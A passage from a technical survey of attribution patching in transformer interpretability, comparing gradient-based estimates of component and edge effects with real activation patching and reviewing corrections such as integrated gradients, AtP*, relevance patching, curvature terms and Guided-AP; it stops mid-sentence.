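One backward pass is still enough. The input to *v* is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so a small change in any of those outputs changes the input by the same amount. Every edge into the same input therefore has the same gradient, which the backward pass computes anyway. This matters because edges far outnumber heads and MLPs. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

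Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC, an earlier algorithm that works backwards from the output and tests each edge by real patching. They used three tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuit better on two of them, and a version of ACDC did better on the third. But the gradient estimates predicted individual effects poorly, explaining only 27% of the variation in the results of real patching on a task about completing Python documentation (*R*² = 0.27). The method can still recover a circuit because that only requires important edges to score higher than unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard.

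The method does not work for every task. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies why language models make mistakes when closing parentheses, reports that edge attribution patching and similar approximations did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, and it uses real patching instead.

### From scores to a set of components

Researchers usually want a set of components as well as a ranking. The simplest way to build one is to sort the edges or components by absolute score and keep the top *k*. The researcher then tests the set's faithfulness by replacing all activations outside it with their corrupted values. The usual measure is

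$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(\text{set}) - F(\text{corrupted})}{F(\text{clean}) - F(\text{corrupted})}$$

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted one, and 2.45 with only the set intact, faithfulness is 5.95/7, or 85%.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies models of protein sequences, set a target of 85% faithfulness. It ranked heads and MLP components with a variant of attribution patching, averaging the scores over 500 input pairs, and tested sets of 100, 200, 300 and more. It then ran a binary search between the two sizes on either side of the target. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) also uses binary search, on edges in Mamba, a type of language model without attention. The search is quick, but it can miss the smallest adequate set if faithfulness does not rise steadily with size, which can happen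 because adding a component that works against the right answer can lower faithfulness.

The faithfulness ratio is also unstable when the clean and corrupted results are close together. Wu and Barez give the example of a multiple-choice question on which the metric was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 on the corrupted question and 0.10 for a set of 5,000 edges. The ratio is above 2, where 1 would be a perfect match, even though the set's result is further from the full model's than the corrupted result is. They replace the ratio with a measure that is 1 when the set matches the full model and falls as it deviates in either direction. The measure reaches 0 once the deviation is as large as the gap between the clean and corrupted results, so this set scores 0.

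A threshold on the score can replace a fixed *k*, but the same threshold does not carry over between tasks. Syed and colleagues used thresholds of 0.077, 0.244 and 0.009 to select the circuits for their three tasks. Scores have the units of the metric, so scores based on a difference in logits are on a different scale from those based on a difference in probabilities.

Both rules can select an edge into a head without selecting any of that head's outgoing edges, in which case the edge has no effect within the set. Some researchers therefore build the set backwards from the output, adding at each step a high-scoring edge that leads to a component already in the set. This guarantees a connected circuit, but each score still estimates the effect of changing one edge alone. The effect of changing two edges together is generally not the sum of their separate effects, so the *k* edges that score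 best individually may not form the best set of *k*.

### Choosing the corruption

As with real patching, the corrupted prompt determines which components can receive a nonzero score. A component with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however large its gradient. When the prompts differ only in which name occurs twice, the ranking omits components that detect English text or signal that a name should come next. This helps isolate one step of a task, but a component that scores zero may still be necessary for the task.

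The prompts in a pair usually match closely, but the linear estimate seems to tolerate poorly matched ones. When Kramár and colleagues paired two unrelated passages of text, attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the components with the largest true effects. Poor matching affects interpretation more, because the top components are then those that respond to any difference between the two passages.

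Another option is to corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors, which requires choosing how much to add. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the amount from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the selected edges changed with it. Evidently, small and large disturbances do not always affect the same components. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at a noise level of about 0.2.

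### Choosing the metric

Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice of metric matters for actual patching. A gradient method also requires a metric with a useful slope, which accuracy lacks because it changes only in steps.

The estimate also fails, less obviously, when the metric is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers often use it to compare a patched model's output with the original output. Before any patch, the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so every component gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference.

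The estimate seems to be about equally accurate for any metric with a useful slope. Kramár and colleagues tried three metrics on indirect-object identification in Pythia-12B, and a corrected version of attribution patching matched real patching about equally well with each. The match was noticeably worse when they patched clean activations into the corrupted run instead of the reverse, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Their test compares estimated and real effects under the same metric, so two metrics can both pass it and still rank the components differently. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to look at more than one metric therefore applies here too.

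The analyst also has to decide which answer the metric should favour. Most studies use the correct one. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) argues that when a model is usually wrong, using the correct answer finds the components that would produce it, not the ones the model relies on. The paper instead computes scores from the model's own answers, then measures the overlap between the top 1% of MLP units for sums written in digits and the top 1% for sums written in words. The model's own answers are better for explaining its behaviour, including its errors, while correct answers are better for finding traces of an ability that the model rarely shows.

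Answers of several tokens raise a further difficulty. Suppose the right answer is 4215, the wrong one is 4280, and the model splits them into "42" and "15" and into "42" and "80". A logit difference on the first token is then zero in every run, because the first tokens are the same, and all the scores are zero as well. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a patching study of how models that process images read bar charts, scores the whole answer:

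$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

At each step, the model receives the earlier tokens of the answer being scored, even if it would have generated different ones. The metric is *S* for the right answer minus *S* for the wrong one. In the example, the shared "42" cancels, so the comparison depends on the second token. The study used real patching, but the sum has a gradient, so the same metric works for attribution patching. Each answer requires a separate pass.

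### How much the ranking changes with the data and settings

Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and ask how much it would vary if someone repeated the search. They measured the real effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompt pairs. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across pairs was about half the mean effect. For the estimates from edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise to an effect that already varies.

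An edge's average score can be reliable even if its score varies between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompt pairs has a standard error of 10% of the mean. But many edges can have nearly equal scores near the cut-off, where small errors determine which ones are included in the set.

To see how much the sets change, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on altered datasets in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. The last column below translates it into shared edges for two sets of 100:

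| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Shared edges out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 72 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 88 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89 |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewriting them did, which is odd. One possible reason is that resampling draws prompts with replacement, so each new dataset repeats some prompts, omits others, and contains less information than the original. The averages also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for only two of their three tasks.

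Changing the settings had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task about completing a range of years, one combination of settings selected 28 edges and another selected 10, with only three in common. The two differed in how they aggregated scores over examples and in whether they replaced activations with averages or with corrupted values. The Jaccard index was 0.086, where the maximum for sets of these sizes is 0.36. On indirect-object identification, the sets had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model at least 69% of the time. Variation among sets that fail to reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence about whether a faithful circuit would be stable.

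Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Their average of 0.561 is well below that threshold. However, the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit with the same core edges in every resample but different peripheral ones would also fail.

Some of the variation may reflect real differences in how a model handles different examples of a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks according to whether each number had one, two or up to eight digits. Sun scored the more than 79,000 edges of Gemma-2-2B on each subtask, using a metric for the next token only, and computed the rank correlation between every pair of subtasks. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families:

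- numbers of equal length
- lengths that differ by one digit
- a longer first number
- a longer second number
- a second number with a single digit

With the bar at 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one group. A ranking for "addition" is therefore an average over several somewhat different rankings.

The families matched differences in performance. Gemma-2-2B was better at sums with the longer number first, in some cases by more than 20%, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the answer. Sun found a similar pattern when the 1.5-billion-parameter model phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions made up of "not" and a truth value. Adding parentheses to these expressions doesn't change their value, but the edge rankings differed significantly and accuracy fell by 40%. However, rank correlation over all edges gives the many unimportant ones as much weight as the few that matter. Researchers should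 also check that rankings differ more between subtasks than between two random samples of the same subtask, because resampling alone can change them considerably.

Wu and Barez found that ranking edges for a single question is less reliable than ranking them by scores averaged over a dataset. In GPT-2 small, sets of 1,000 edges chosen for individual indirect-object sentences recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one set of 1,000 chosen by averaged scores recovered about 65% over the whole dataset. They attribute the difference to noisy gradients and interactions between edges. An irrelevant edge can score high on one sentence by chance, and averaging reduces its score.

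Rewording a question sometimes gave a better ranking of edges. For questions from MMLU, Wu and Barez scored the edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the original wording and nine paraphrases, built a set of edges from each ranking, and kept the set that came closest to the full model's result on the original question. With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, the chosen sets averaged about 0.6 on the paper's faithfulness measure. Sets built from the original wording alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Averaging the ten rankings was no better than using the original ranking.

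Part of this gain may be due to selection. Wu and Barez chose the best of ten sets using the same question and measure that they reported, so a set could be chosen because it happened to match the model's output. They looked for a common mechanism by comparing the 500-edge sets from one indirect-object sentence and its substitutes with a set for the whole task. All the sets shared 66 edges, far more than random selection would produce, although the model may use some of these for any text. Another 23 edges appeared in every set except the one from the original sentence.

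## Where the gradient estimate goes wrong and how it is corrected

A gradient estimate is exact only when the metric changes in a straight line between an activation's current value and its replacement. For example, suppose the metric is the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1) of a component's activation, and a patch changes the activation from 6 to 0. The metric falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a true change of −0.498. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, less than a thirtieth of the true change.

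The estimate fails here because the curve is saturated, or almost flat, at the starting point. The opposite patch, from 0 to 6, starts on the steepest part of the curve and gives an estimate of 1.5, three times the true effect. An underestimate does more harm than an overestimate when researchers patch only the top-ranked components, because a component with a score of −0.015 would probably not be among them.

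### Averaging the slope along the path

In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients as a way to attribute a network's output to its inputs. The method averages the slope over the whole path instead of taking it at one end. For a component *o* that a patch changes by Δ*o*, the score is

$$\text{IG}(o) = \Delta o\cdot\int_{0}^{1}\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial o}\right|_{o+t\,\Delta o}dt$$

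If only this component moves, the score equals the true change in the metric, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a few points. For the sigmoid, the slopes at 5, 3 and 1 are 0.007, 0.045 and 0.197, which average 0.0828. The estimate is therefore −6 × 0.0828 = −0.497.

Integrated gradients on single components takes a lot of compute, because each point needs a forward and a backward pass and every component has its own path. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with ten points each takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for a whole task. Actually patching the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, actual patching needs about a thirtieth of the compute, and it has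 no approximation error. Integrated gradients on single components is therefore useful for checking other estimates, but not for saving compute.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), avoids this cost by moving everything at once. The usual version blends the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. With *S* blends, the score of an edge from *u* to *v* is

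$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}\right|_{\text{blend } s}$$

EAP-IG takes *S* forward and backward passes per prompt pair, however many edges the model has. In one timing test, it scored all the edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 4.9 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for plain EAP.

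But EAP-IG moves all the components together, which changes what the score measures. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations, both of which change from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone lowers the metric by 1, and attribution patching estimates this correctly. When both move together, each activation's gradient shrinks as the other activation falls, so the average gradient is 0.5 and each component scores −0.5. The two scores add up to the total change, but neither equals the effect of patching that component alone. Moving components together can also give nonzero scores to two components that back each other up, even though patching either one alone changes nothing. EAP-IG may therefore be better for finding a set of components, but it doesn't always estimate the effect of a single component more accurately.

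### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) was an early and influential paper that used integrated gradients inside a language model. Dai and colleagues gave BERT fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts, such as a country's capital. They scored each MLP neuron by integrating the gradient of the right answer's probability as the neuron's activation rose from zero to its actual value, and kept the neurons that scored highly on several wordings of the same fact. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it, so Dai and colleagues proposed that the neurons express the fact.

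Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They found that the same procedure also picks out neurons for grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. Changing the neurons shifted the model's probabilities, but often not enough to change its answer. They concluded that calling the contents of these neurons "knowledge" is an overstatement.

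The criticism is mostly about how to interpret the score. If only one neuron's activation changes, its integrated-gradients score equals the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. The score can be accurate even if the neuron takes part in many other predictions, or if the fact depends on many other parts of the model.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Saturation is especially common in attention. A head compares the query vector at one position with the key vectors at that and earlier positions, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its score. A head that attends almost entirely to one token therefore behaves much like the opening example. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, and that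 patching these often changed the attention weights a great deal.

Their improved method, AtP\*, calculates this step exactly. For a query, it combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, works out the new attention weights *A*, and uses the gradient only from there on:

$$\text{score}(q) = (A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{clean}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial A}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

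If the rest of the model were linear in the attention weight, this correction would recover the full −0.498 in the sigmoid example. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, because nothing after the softmax has to run again.

Attribution patching can also miss a component whose effects on the metric through different paths have opposite signs. Suppose a head raises the metric by 5 through its direct effect on the output and lowers it by 4 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the effect through the later layer by 25%, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0, and the method misses the head.

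To catch such cases, AtP\* includes a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer in the example gives an estimate of 5, and blocking any other layer gives 0. The final score is 5/11, or about 0.45, which is still too low but may be enough to put the head on a shortlist. GradDrop discards the sign of the effect. Reusing intermediate results cuts the number of extra backward passes by about half.

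Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons that attribution patching had badly underestimated and GradDrop had ranked higher. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the problem even without GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for a single prompt pair. For a dataset, they recommend only the query and key correction for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

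Researchers can also use a statistical check for important components that the ranking still misses. They patch random subsets of components and, for each component outside the top of the ranking, compare the results for subsets that include it with the results for those that don't. A t-test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any missed component. The check assumes that effects roughly add up, and it works best on a dataset, where it takes far fewer runs than patching every component on every prompt.

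### Replacing the gradient with another backward rule

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output value back through a network and divides it among the components that produced it. In a transformer, relevance propagation amounts to an ordinary backward pass that treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights, the number by which layer normalisation divides, and the factor by which an activation function multiplies its input.

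GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The corrected rule holds this factor constant when it estimates the effect of changing the input. At an input of −0.75, the factor is 0.227 and the curve is at the bottom of a shallow dip, so the slope is almost zero. Raising the input to 0 raises the output by 0.17. The gradient predicts almost no change, while the rule correctly predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. Lowering the input to −3 also raises the output by 0.17, but the rule predicts a fall of 0.51. The rule is exact for GELU when the replacement value is zero, but for other replacement values it can be less accurate than the gradient.

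Even so, relevance patching did well on indirect-object identification. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching and attribution patching with real patching in eight models, using 100 prompt pairs. Relevance patching agreed better with real patching overall, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. A few extreme values can dominate this kind of correlation, so 0.006 doesn't necessarily mean that attribution patching was wrong about most MLP outputs.

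The method takes no more compute than attribution patching, but it needs a suitable rule for every type of layer. The rules can also miss some effects. Treating attention weights as constants ignores all influence through queries and keys, so a component that only changes where a later head attends would score zero.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation seemed a likely source of error in attribution patching. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so the gradient is near zero in the direction of a patch that mainly lengthens the vector. Nanda called layer normalisation "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" and suggested treating the divisor as a constant.

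Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced each divisor with a fixed average, one at a time, and fine-tuned the model between removals. The finished models were only slightly worse at predicting text than the originals. They then compared attribution patching with real patching of the residual stream in GPT-2 small, using 480 indirect-object prompts.

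Attribution patching was no more accurate in a model without layer normalisation than in one that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept it. The average improvement per layer was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), measured in normalised logit difference summed over token positions. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the model. Their result covers one task in one small model, but it suggests that the gains from relevance patching owe more to its other rules than to freezing the layer-normalisation divisor.

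### Softmax redistribution

A gradient can also be small because changing a single component really does have little effect. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in attention. If a head attends strongly to two positions that carry similar information, lowering one attention score makes the softmax shift weight to the other position, so the head's output barely changes.

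Suppose a head has attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 for three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output, the weighted average of the values, is 0.991. Setting one of the high scores to 0 lowers the output by 0.009, while setting both to 0 lowers it by 0.324. The gradient estimate for setting one score to 0 is a drop of 0.018, which is twice the true effect but still small.

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) is meant to give such scores more credit. In the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which spreads the attention weights more evenly. In the example, this changes the estimate for one score from −0.018 to −0.059. The new estimate is closer to the score's share of the joint effect, though further from the effect of changing that score alone. GIM also freezes the divisor in layer normalisation and halves gradients where the model multiplies two variable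 quantities.

Edin and colleagues compare the problem to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot at the same time. Either shot would have been fatal, so removing one makes no difference, but both soldiers are responsible. This is a reasonable view of importance, but it differs from the effect of a single component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared both GIM and plain attribution patching with real patching on the most important heads, and found GIM significantly less accurate on 12 of 13 tasks. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.7%, while plain attribution patching's was 18.1%. Across all the heads of Pythia-410M, however, GIM lowered the typical error from 4.4% to 2.6%, slightly better than AtP\* at 2.9%.

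### Adding a term for curvature

Zhang and Wang, in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If a patch changes a component's activation by δ, the error of attribution patching is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives (the curvature) of the metric with respect to the activation, and Φ is a remainder. The remainder is at most *L*‖δ‖³/6, where *L* measures how fast the curvature itself changes along the path. Halving the size of a patch therefore divides the curvature term by four and the limit on the remainder by eight.

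The one-step correction adds the curvature term to the estimate. It computes the product *H*δ by differentiating the gradient, without needing the whole matrix *H*. In Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

For the sigmoid, the curvature term is −0.044, so the corrected estimate is −0.059. That is still less than an eighth of the true change, because the curve bends mostly between 4 and 0, and the second derivative at 6 contains little information about that region. The multi-step correction divides the patch into *K* equal steps and computes a new slope and curvature at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate for the sigmoid is −0.488. In general, the error bound shrinks with the square of *K*, while the amount of computation grows in proportion to *K*.

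#### A warning score

The same curvature term gives a reliability score, where Δ̂ is the attribution-patching estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

The score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate, so a score near 0 means that the correction would hardly change the estimate. For the sigmoid, the score is 0.044/0.015, or about 3. This correctly marks the estimate as unreliable but understates the error, which is about 33 times the estimate.

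In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identifies estimates with errors above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of them, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large. They propose screening all components with attribution patching, flagging those with high scores, and correcting only the flagged ones. But calculating the score already requires the curvature term, and the one-step correction then takes only a single addition. Flagging therefore saves compute only if the next step needs more of it, as the multi-step correction and real patching do.

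#### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component's own activation function. They compared the curvature of the activation function with that of the metric for MLP neurons in three models. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

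This comparison probably overstates their case. By the chain rule, an activation function's contribution to the metric's curvature is its own curvature multiplied by the slope of the metric with respect to the function's output. The formula they tested leaves out that slope, so the two quantities have different units and would differ even if the activation function caused all the error.

In their other results, the median error for neurons in Pythia-410M was 35.2% when they patched before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched after it. A real patch has the same effect in either place, so most of the 35.2% seems to come from the activation function. Scoring neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do, avoids this error without any drawback. The argument about the rest of the network is more convincing for attention heads and the residual stream, where no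 activation function comes directly after the patch.

#### How much the correction helps

Across all attention heads, the one-step correction reduced the typical error by 72% to 90%, depending on the model. The results were more mixed for the five heads with the largest true effects. The table gives their average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
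|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that one step overshot and more than doubled the error. Dividing the patch into steps solved this. With equal compute, the five-step correction was statistically tied with integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and better on the other two.

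Integrated gradients on a single component should approach the true effect as the number of points grows. On the factual tasks, however, its error was still 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B, and in Pythia-410M the error rose from 17.3% to 18.5% when the number of points increased from 10 to 35. Two different methods levelled off at the same large error, which suggests a mismatch between the estimates and the real patches that better handling of curvature would not fix. They may have covered different token positions.

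The correction improved the estimate for the head that attribution patching had left out of the top 20 in GPT-2 small. One step raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, closer to the true effect of 0.765, and moved the head from 27th to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 was well above the threshold.

#### Correcting many components at once

The correction takes less computation if one calculation can serve many components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes computing *H*δ for all components together in two backward passes and reading off each component's part. However, each part then includes terms for that component's interactions with all the others, while the correction for a single-component effect should include only the component's own curvature.

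These interactions can be large. Later work by the same two researchers and Minxing Zheng compared each head's curvature with the combined size of its interactions in Qwen3-8B. With all 1,152 heads included, the interactions were 77 times as large as the curvature for the median head. A separate calculation for each component avoids the problem but loses the main advantage over real patching.

### Learning the errors from a few real patches

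That later work is *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). Two of its three authors also wrote *When Attribution Patching Lies*, so the comparisons below between the two approaches come from people who designed both. Their method, Guided-AP, measures some errors by real patching and uses them to correct the other estimates, instead of calculating the errors from the model's derivatives.

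For a single prompt pair, the method uses 256 real patches in each layer:

1. Run attribution patching and divide the neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates.
2. Patch 64 neurons for real, drawn equally from the eight groups, and find the median error of their estimates.
3. Spend the other 192 patches on the remaining neurons with the largest estimates, and replace those estimates with the measured effects.
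4. Add the median error from step 2 to every estimate that is still unmeasured.

This works when most errors have the same sign. If three sampled neurons have true effects 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07 above their estimates, the method adds 0.03 to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. Using the median keeps the third neuron's larger error from distorting the correction. The sample also has to be representative. When the median came from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

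The baseline method spent the same amount of time as Guided-AP, but used it to run real patches on the neurons with the largest estimates and left the other estimates uncorrected. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was lower than the baseline's by 17% on indirect-object identification, 26% on facts and 20% on subject–verb agreement. It was 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B.

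These gains matter more for measuring effects than for ranking neurons. Adding the same number to all the unmeasured estimates doesn't change their order, unless the ranking ignores their sign. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Part of the shared error seems to come from rounding. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the reference effects from more precise outputs, the gains in Gemma-2-9B fell to between 10% and 23%.

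Guided-AP can also correct estimates of average effects over a dataset, because a component's error tends to recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 real patches on 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the average estimates by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. The patches covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, so most of the error came from a small share of them.

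The correction did not help on every task. It raised the error by 52% on indirect-object identification in Qwen2.5-7B and had no clear benefit for subject–verb agreement. One likely reason is that the researchers chose which heads to patch on each prompt by the size of their estimates, so the measured errors were not typical of those heads on other prompts. The initial patches also take time, so even where the correction helped, it became a better use of compute than extra real patches only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

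### What each remedy costs and requires

The table compares the extra compute per prompt pair, beyond ordinary attribution patching:

| Remedy | Extra compute | What it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, one component at a time | A forward and backward pass per point, per component | Only gradients | Slower than real patching |
| EAP-IG | A forward and backward pass per blend, for all edges together | A number of blends | Mixes in interactions between components |
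| AtP\* query and key correction | Less than two forward passes | Access to attention weights | Corrects only saturation in attention |
| GradDrop | Up to one backward pass per layer | Control over the gradient at each layer | Loses the sign of the effect |
| Relevance patching | Almost none | A rule for each type of layer | Rules can be wrong for some patches |
| GIM | Almost none | A modified backward pass and a temperature | Estimates something other than the single-component effect |
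| One-step curvature correction | One extra backward pass per component, or for all together with interactions mixed in | Second derivatives | Can overshoot on large patches |
| Multi-step curvature correction | Two backward passes per step, per component | Second derivatives | Can be slower than real patching |
| Guided-AP | 256 real patches per layer in the main tests | Errors that components or prompts share | Can make estimates worse when errors do not carry over |

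Zhang and colleagues timed several of these methods on the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. The curvature corrections and integrated gradients covered only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects:

| Method | Error, indirect object | Seconds per layer | Error, facts | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
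| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| AtP\* with real patches | 1.29% | 3.5 | 1.72% | 2.7 |
| One-step curvature correction | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five-step curvature correction | 1.31% | 169.2 | 1.76% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 147.1 | 1.76% | 146.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Real patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 53.4 |

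The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than real patching of the whole layer. It also lowered the total error only slightly, because most of the error was spread over thousands of neurons that it did not correct. Real patches run quickly in large batches, whereas the researchers ran the second-derivative calculations one at a time, so a better implementation might reduce the difference in running time.

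A researcher should work out how long real patching would take before using an elaborate correction. Real patching is often feasible for a thousand attention heads, but usually not for millions of neurons or edges. When it isn't feasible, it makes sense to start with a correction that needs little compute, such as AtP\* or relevance patching, and use the remaining compute for real patches, including some on a random sample of lower-ranked components.

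## Scoring a neuron by how far the hidden representation moves without it

Gradient scores need a metric to differentiate. Another family of importance scores measures only how much the model's internal vectors change, so it needs no metric, no correct answers and no backward pass. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, used a score of this kind to find the neurons that a model needs for a particular language, and later work on safety has adopted it. For a neuron *N* in layer *i* and a text *c*, the score is

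$$\text{Imp}(N \mid c) = \left\lVert T_i^{\setminus N}(h_i) - T_i(h_i) \right\rVert_2$$

where *h*<sub>i</sub> is the residual stream entering the layer and *T*<sub>i</sub>(*h*<sub>i</sub>) is the stream leaving it. The version marked \\*N* is the same layer with all of the neuron's weights at zero. The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so a neuron whose removal changes the output by (3, 4) scores 5.

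This is a zero ablation, but Zhao and colleagues measure its result at the end of the same layer, before later layers process the change. They also use the word "neuron" more broadly than most researchers, for any single row or column of a weight matrix. In an attention block, a neuron is therefore one dimension of the query, key or value vectors.

### MLP neurons

Removing neurons one at a time would be slow, but for the MLP there is an exact shortcut. The block's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

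$$h_{\text{ffn}} = \sum_k a_k w_k$$

where *a*<sub>k</sub> is the neuron's activation and *w*<sub>k</sub> is its output vector, the direction it adds to the stream. Removing neuron *k* takes one term out of the sum. The MLP is the last block in the layer, so nothing else in the layer reacts, and the score on one token is

$$\text{Imp}(k) = |a_k| \, \lVert w_k \rVert$$

One forward pass is enough to score all the MLP neurons, because it computes every activation and the output vectors are fixed. Zhao and colleagues write the calculation with a mask matrix that isolates each activation, but this gives the same product. For a text of several tokens, the square root of the sum of the squared activations replaces |*a*<sub>k</sub>|. Longer texts therefore produce higher scores, so neurons pass a fixed threshold more easily.

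Neither factor depends on the answer that the task requires. A neuron gets the same score whether it favours the right answer, a wrong one or neither. A gradient score for removing the same neuron has the size

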